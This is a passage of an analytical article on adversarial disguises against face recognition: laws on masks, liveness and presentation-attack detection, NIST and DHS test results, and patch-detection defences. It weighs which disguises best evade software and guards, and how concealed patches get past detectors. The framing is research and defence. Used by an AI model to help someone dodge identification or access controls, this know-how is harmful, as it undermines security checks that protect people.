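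Ordinary clothing that leaves the face visible may not stop the software from flagging the wearer. In Victoria in 2026, the system flagged a man in a hoodie and baseball cap, and officers handcuffed him. The Straits Times attributes the stop to the alert and doesn't suggest that his clothes made anyone suspicious.

Rules on face coverings can make a visible countermeasure risky even when it works. Malle notes that Hong Kong banned masks in October 2019 after protesters had used plain medical ones to hide their faces. In the CV Dazzle guidelines published by DIS Magazine, Harvey warned that masks and disguises could be illegal in some cities, including New York, and told readers that camouflage must not look like either. In *Masking protest* (September 2026), Sampson, a former UK Biometrics Commissioner, presented masks and AI surveillance at protests as an identification problem for police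 around the world.

Whether such a rule covers an adversarial pattern would depend on its wording. A ban on masks might not cover eye shadow or patterned glasses, while a ban on disguising one's identity could cover both if a court accepted that the wearer meant to mislead a camera. The rule would also be harder to enforce against an inconspicuous pattern, because an officer would first have to recognise it.

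### Signs of criminal use

According to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Activists Protest Widespread Facial Recognition With Face Paint* (2020), an employee of the Russian technology company Yandex designed makeup that blocked face recognition in 2017, then ended the project because he feared that people would use it to commit crimes. His decision shows only that he thought such use was possible.

In the survey by Cao and colleagues, half of the participants said that some of their customers had already reported problems with adversarial attacks. The question was about illicit businesses that mass-produce attacks with simple technology. The answers include no specific incident, system or loss, and the paper calls the reported attacks "perceptible" in one place and "adversarial" in another. The attacks could have used printed photographs or edited image files, so the survey doesn't establish that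 anyone has worn a computed pattern to commit a crime.

Criminals also have simpler options than computed patterns. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Wigs, masks and photographs have the same advantages. A computed pattern makes most sense for someone who must show guards her face while hiding her identity from software. She also has the strongest reason to make the pattern look ordinary. If she succeeds, the operator may see only a missed match, which looks the same as an ordinary recognition error.

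## What automated checks detect

Software can flag disguises that people overlook and miss others that they would notice immediately. Passers-by in the bench study rarely mentioned the realistic silicone mask unprompted. In a NIST test, the best program flagged all 207 pictures of people in silicone masks, although those masks may have been less realistic. Anyone standing near an attacker who holds up a photograph can see the sheet of paper, but if the program receives a tightly framed picture, the paper's edges aren't in it. An attacker who faces both a guard and a program therefore needs a disguise that neither will flag.

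### Attacks accepted and genuine users rejected

Presentation attack detection can fail in two ways, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines a rate for each. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the proportion of attacks the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the proportion of genuine presentations it rejects as attacks.

Suppose a check scores each picture from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack) and rejects any that score above a threshold. An operator tries it on 1,000 genuine users and 100 attackers. At a threshold of 0.6, it rejects 10 genuine users and accepts 20 attackers, so the BPCER is 1% and the APCER is 20%. At 0.2, it rejects 60 genuine users and accepts 4 attackers, so the BPCER is 6% and the APCER is 4%. A bank might prefer the stricter threshold of 0.2, while a busy border gate might not have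 enough staff to handle the extra rejections.

Attacks are usually much rarer in real use than in a test. If one visitor in 1,000 is an attacker, the stricter setting produces about 60 false alarms for each real one. Staff who have just cleared 60 innocent people may not look closely at the next person's glasses.

### Signs of a live face

Checks for a live face can stop photographs, but someone wearing adversarial glasses really is alive.

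Texture checks look for paper grain, screen pixels, the edge of a sheet or the surface of a silicone mask. A program trained on photographs of whole printed faces may accept a person wearing a small sticker, because most of the image is real skin. Blur from a poor camera, compression or heavy makeup can make real skin look artificial, so texture checks can also reject genuine users.

Depth checks measure shape, so they expose a flat photograph. A time-of-flight sensor, for example, measures how long light takes to return from each part of the scene. Makeup and ordinary-shaped glasses barely change the shape of the face, so they should pass. A thick scarf or hair across the face could cause a false rejection.

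An attacker who wants to cover more of her face can use a raised covering. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes AT3D, in which researchers 3D-printed textured surfaces and pasted them on volunteers' faces. Wearers passed for other people on two commercial recognition services, a phone and an access-control system. The researchers also report that images of the designs helped them pass commercial anti-spoofing services. A raised covering gives a depth sensor a face-like shape to measure, but people can notice its edges and thickness more easily than makeup.

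Skin, paper and ink can reflect near-infrared light differently, so infrared checks can detect a printed face that looks right in visible light. Sunglasses and strong sunlight can interfere with the measurement and cause false rejections.

Movement checks detect blinking or changes in the face over time, and active systems require the user to blink or turn their head. Someone wearing adversarial glasses can do both, but turning may still expose the attack because the pattern may not fool the recognition model from the side. Legitimate users may also fail the check if they have difficulty moving their heads or misunderstand the instructions.

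### Independent tests

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's test of 82 programs from 45 developers. The programs analysed stored colour pictures and videos, so the test didn't cover depth sensors, infrared or checks that require the user to move. Developers could submit a program to detect impersonation, evasion (dodging) or both. The table gives the lowest APCER that any program achieved on still pictures when it rejected 1% of genuine ones.

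| Attack | Impersonation check | Evasion check |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or displayed photograph | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, zoomed in so that the edges don't show | 0.5% | 6% |
| Silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Ordinary protective mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed attack, "Type 4" | 13% | 62% |

These are the best results, and the best program differed from row to row. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate programs gave better results than the best single program on every impersonation attack and most evasion attacks. On the same attacks, programs for detecting impersonation generally did better than those for detecting evasion, which is a disadvantage for an operator trying to catch people who evade a watchlist.

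The Maryland Test Facility ran the more recent Remote Identity Validation Rally for the US Department of Homeland Security, testing 12 passive systems, which need no action from the user, and six active ones. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one passive system met the required APCER. Paravision (2026) says it made that system, which accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

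Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Identy.io's active system accepted no attacks but rejected 6% of genuine users, just above the 5% limit. Idemia's active system accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users, and each check took an average of 23 seconds. Only three companies, including these two, revealed that they had taken part in this track, so the named figures come from the better performers.

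Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier Homeland Security test, the median error rate on screen and printout attacks was 2%, but one system had an error rate of 88%. Error rates also varied significantly with the type of smartphone.

None of these tests shows how well the products detect adversarial patterns. NIST kept six of its nine attack types secret, and the three it disclosed don't involve computed patterns. Some of its protective masks were made of patterned fabric, but these were commonly used masks. Facephi, a vendor in the earlier Homeland Security test, lists prints, screens, paper masks and "sophisticated attacks" that need specialised hardware. The last group could include adversarial patterns, but neither Facephi's description nor accounts of the newer test mention them.

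### Rules on glasses, hats and masks

NIST gives closed eyes and blur as examples of reasons for face-quality software to refuse a picture. An operator can also refuse any picture in which something covers the face. This rule applies regardless of pattern, so it stops ordinary tortoiseshell glasses frames as well as adversarial ones.

Such rules flag many ordinary things. At a setting that rejected 1% of genuine pictures, two programs in the NIST test flagged all 1,209 pictures of people in protective masks, though few people would have found the masks odd during the pandemic. The tenth-best program missed 51% of these pictures. A strict rule may also turn away people with bandages, thick glasses or religious head coverings. A related rule, which requires the area around the face to be visible, helped commercial services reject most of the AdvColor prints.

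A phone or border gate can prompt users to remove their glasses and try again, but a street camera can't. A rule against glasses also doesn't cover makeup, which the operator would have to ban separately.

### Training on covered faces

Another defence makes the recognition model harder to fool, without rejecting pictures. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that two leading defences had limited effect against three well-known physical attacks. They proposed training the model on pictures partly covered by a small rectangle. For each picture, the software chooses a position for the rectangle, fills it with a pattern computed to mislead the model, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

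This method relies on the perturbation being confined to a small area. It doesn't reject anyone as an attacker, but it could still cause recognition errors, because a model that learns to rely less on any one part of the face may confuse two people whose faces differ mainly in one part.

Wu and colleagues reported high robustness to the attacks they studied, including eyeglass frames. Two years later, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, tested the defence against a wider range of attacks. They first compared four attacks on undefended models:

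- Faint changes to the whole image, by at most 8 steps out of 255.
- Patterned eyeglass frames.
- Rectangular stickers on the cheeks and forehead, covering about 20% of the image.
- A face mask with a grid of 128 coloured cells, coarse enough to print on cloth.

The next table averages the published dodging rates over five models, each of which matched faces against a list of 100 people. In the last column, each pattern had to work on 20 faces and the attacker knew the model.

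| Attack | Attacker knows nothing about the model | Attacker knows its architecture | Attacker knows everything | One pattern for 20 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 75.6% | 91.4% | 97.8% | 10.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 10.8% | 54.8% | 99.2% | 20.4% |
| Stickers | 2.2% | 39.6% | 97.4% | 14.0% |
| Face mask | 27.6% | 67.6% | 99.6% | 70.6% |

When attackers had full knowledge of the target system, all four attacks nearly always worked, so the choice of object made little difference. When they knew less, the mask was the most successful of the three wearable attacks, and it led by a wide margin when one pattern had to work for many people. Its size probably helped, but size wasn't the only factor, since the large stickers did worse than the glasses. Tong and colleagues had deliberately put the stickers on less important parts of the face.

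Wearable attacks transferred better to models that compare embeddings, as most deployed systems do, than to models that choose an identity from a list. An attacker who wore eyeglasses and knew nothing about the target model dodged two embedding models in 79% and 54% of cases, and two list-based models in 23% and 13%.

Tong and colleagues then used the rectangle method to retrain the five models that chose from a list. The mask still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of them. On the fifth, FaceNet, the mask's success rate fell from 100% to 24%, but the training helped much less against glasses and stickers. A defence that works against one object may therefore fail against another, even when both are visible and cover part of the face.

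All of these attacks were drawn onto image files, so the results don't show how a cloth mask would perform in front of a camera. The mask's figures also include errors caused by covering the nose and mouth, because the success rate counts every misidentification. The figures show how much a wearer might gain from a large covering that people accept as normal.

### Finding a patch and removing it

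Other defences look for the patch itself. Most of them rely on saliency, which is how much a part of the picture affects the model's answer. Wang and colleagues describe SentiNet, which pastes the most salient regions onto clean pictures and treats a region as malicious if it consistently makes the model get those pictures wrong. TaintRadar instead changes the important regions and measures how much the model's answers vary, because they tend to vary more for adversarial pictures than for genuine ones.

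Jujutsu uses saliency to locate the patch, then removes it by having a generative network fill the space to match the surrounding picture. DIFFender adds noise to the picture and reconstructs it several times with a diffusion model. The model tends to reconstruct the patch badly, so differences between the results show where the patch is.

Some newer methods are specific to faces. One compares small areas of a suspicious picture with a reference picture of the same person to find differences that an accessory might cause. Another, RADAP, trains both the recognition model and a patch finder on partly covered faces, with extra emphasis on the patch's edges.

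These methods can also mistake an innocent feature for an attack. An eye patch, a birthmark or heavy frames may strongly affect a recognition score because they help to distinguish the person. Removing such a feature could lower the person's match score against their own record, and a method that looks for differences might flag someone who has just bought new glasses.

An attacker who knows about a detector can search for a pattern that fools both the detector and the recognition system. Tong and colleagues note that attacks of this kind have broken many defences. Sharif and colleagues ran such a search for their learned eyeglasses, and people found the resulting designs slightly less realistic. Wang and colleagues' review gives no success rates for the face-specific methods against an attacker who knows how they work, so it remains uncertain how well they protect against one.

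A certified defence offers a mathematical guarantee against any patch within a stated limit, even if the attacker knows the method. PatchCleanser, for instance, masks different parts of the picture and compares the model's answers. Researchers have rarely applied certified defences to face recognition. A mask large enough to cover a pair of glasses would also cover the eyes, so the defence might cause more errors in ordinary recognition.

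### Hiding a patch from people and from software

If a detector relies on a patch standing out, a less visible patch may also be harder for the software to find. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested this with patches that covered 14% of an image. They chose the position with the highest value of

$$G = \sum \frac{J}{S},$$

where the sum covers every pixel in the patch. $J$ measures how strongly that part of the picture affects the model's answer, and $S$ how easily people would notice a change there. Smooth areas have a high $S$ and busy textures a low one. If one position has an average $J$ of 0.8 and $S$ of 0.4, and another has 0.5 and 0.1, the averages give ratios of 2 and 5. The search would probably favour the second, where the model is less sensitive but the attacker can make larger changes. It also changes red, green and blue by the same amount, which helps to preserve the original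 colour.

In one study, 28 people with a background in machine learning picked out the altered picture 4.2% of the time. They picked it out 94.5% of the time when it was made with a rival method, MPGD, which changes pixels by at most 16 steps.

Dutta and Zhang then tested several kinds of patch against six defences. The table shows how often the model still gave the attacker's chosen answer for three of them. Google Patch is an older method that does not try to conceal the patch.

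| Defence | Google Patch | MPGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| DW | 1.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

IAP did best against every defence, although Dutta and Zhang computed its patches on the undefended model. The MPGD results show that people and software notice different things. People nearly always spotted the MPGD patches, but the patches survived four of the six defences at least 79% of the time.

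The defence tests used image files of everyday objects, and the attacker wanted the model to label them as toasters. Dutta and Zhang also attacked face recognition models in image files, with average success rates between 94.5% and 99.4%, but they didn't test the defences on those faces. The patches on faces generally scored worse on visual similarity than those on objects, perhaps because smooth skin has little texture to hide a change. In a small test with objects, printed patches worked 70% of the time on average. On a moving face, a patch would need extra strength, which could make it visible again to people and detectors.

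### Multiplying the chances

An attacker at a staffed door has to fool the recognition model, pass the automated check and avoid a challenge from the guard. If these outcomes were independent, her overall chance of success would be the product of the three separate chances. The following numbers are made up.

| Disguise | Fools the model | Passes the check | Goes unchallenged | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
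| Ordinary-looking glasses | 50% | 80% | 90% | 36% |
| Raised face covering | 80% | 70% | 40% | 22% |

Which disguise works better again depends on whether a guard is present. Against the software alone, the covering has a 56% chance of success and the glasses have a 40% chance.

But the outcomes usually aren't independent, because the same conditions affect more than one of them. Suppose a pattern has an average 50% chance of fooling the model and a 50% chance of passing the check. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of doing both. But if both chances are 90% in dim light and 10% in bright light, and half the attempts take place in each, the overall chance is 41%. If instead one chance is 90% in dim light and 10% in bright light, and the other is the reverse, the overall chance is only 9%.

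Pattern strength can have this second effect. Higher contrast may fool the recognition model more often while making the pattern easier for a patch detector or a guard to notice. One outcome can also directly change the next, since a guard is more likely to look closely at someone whom the software has just rejected. The correct calculation is therefore

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M) \times P(C \mid M) \times P(U \mid M, C),$$

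where $M$ means fooling the model, $C$ passing the check and $U$ going unchallenged. The second factor is the chance of passing the check among attempts that fool the model, and the third is the chance of going unchallenged among attempts that do both. A researcher can estimate these only by following the same attempts through all three stages. Multiplying a success rate from one paper, an APCER from a NIST table and a noticing rate from a mask study could give an answer several times too high or too low.
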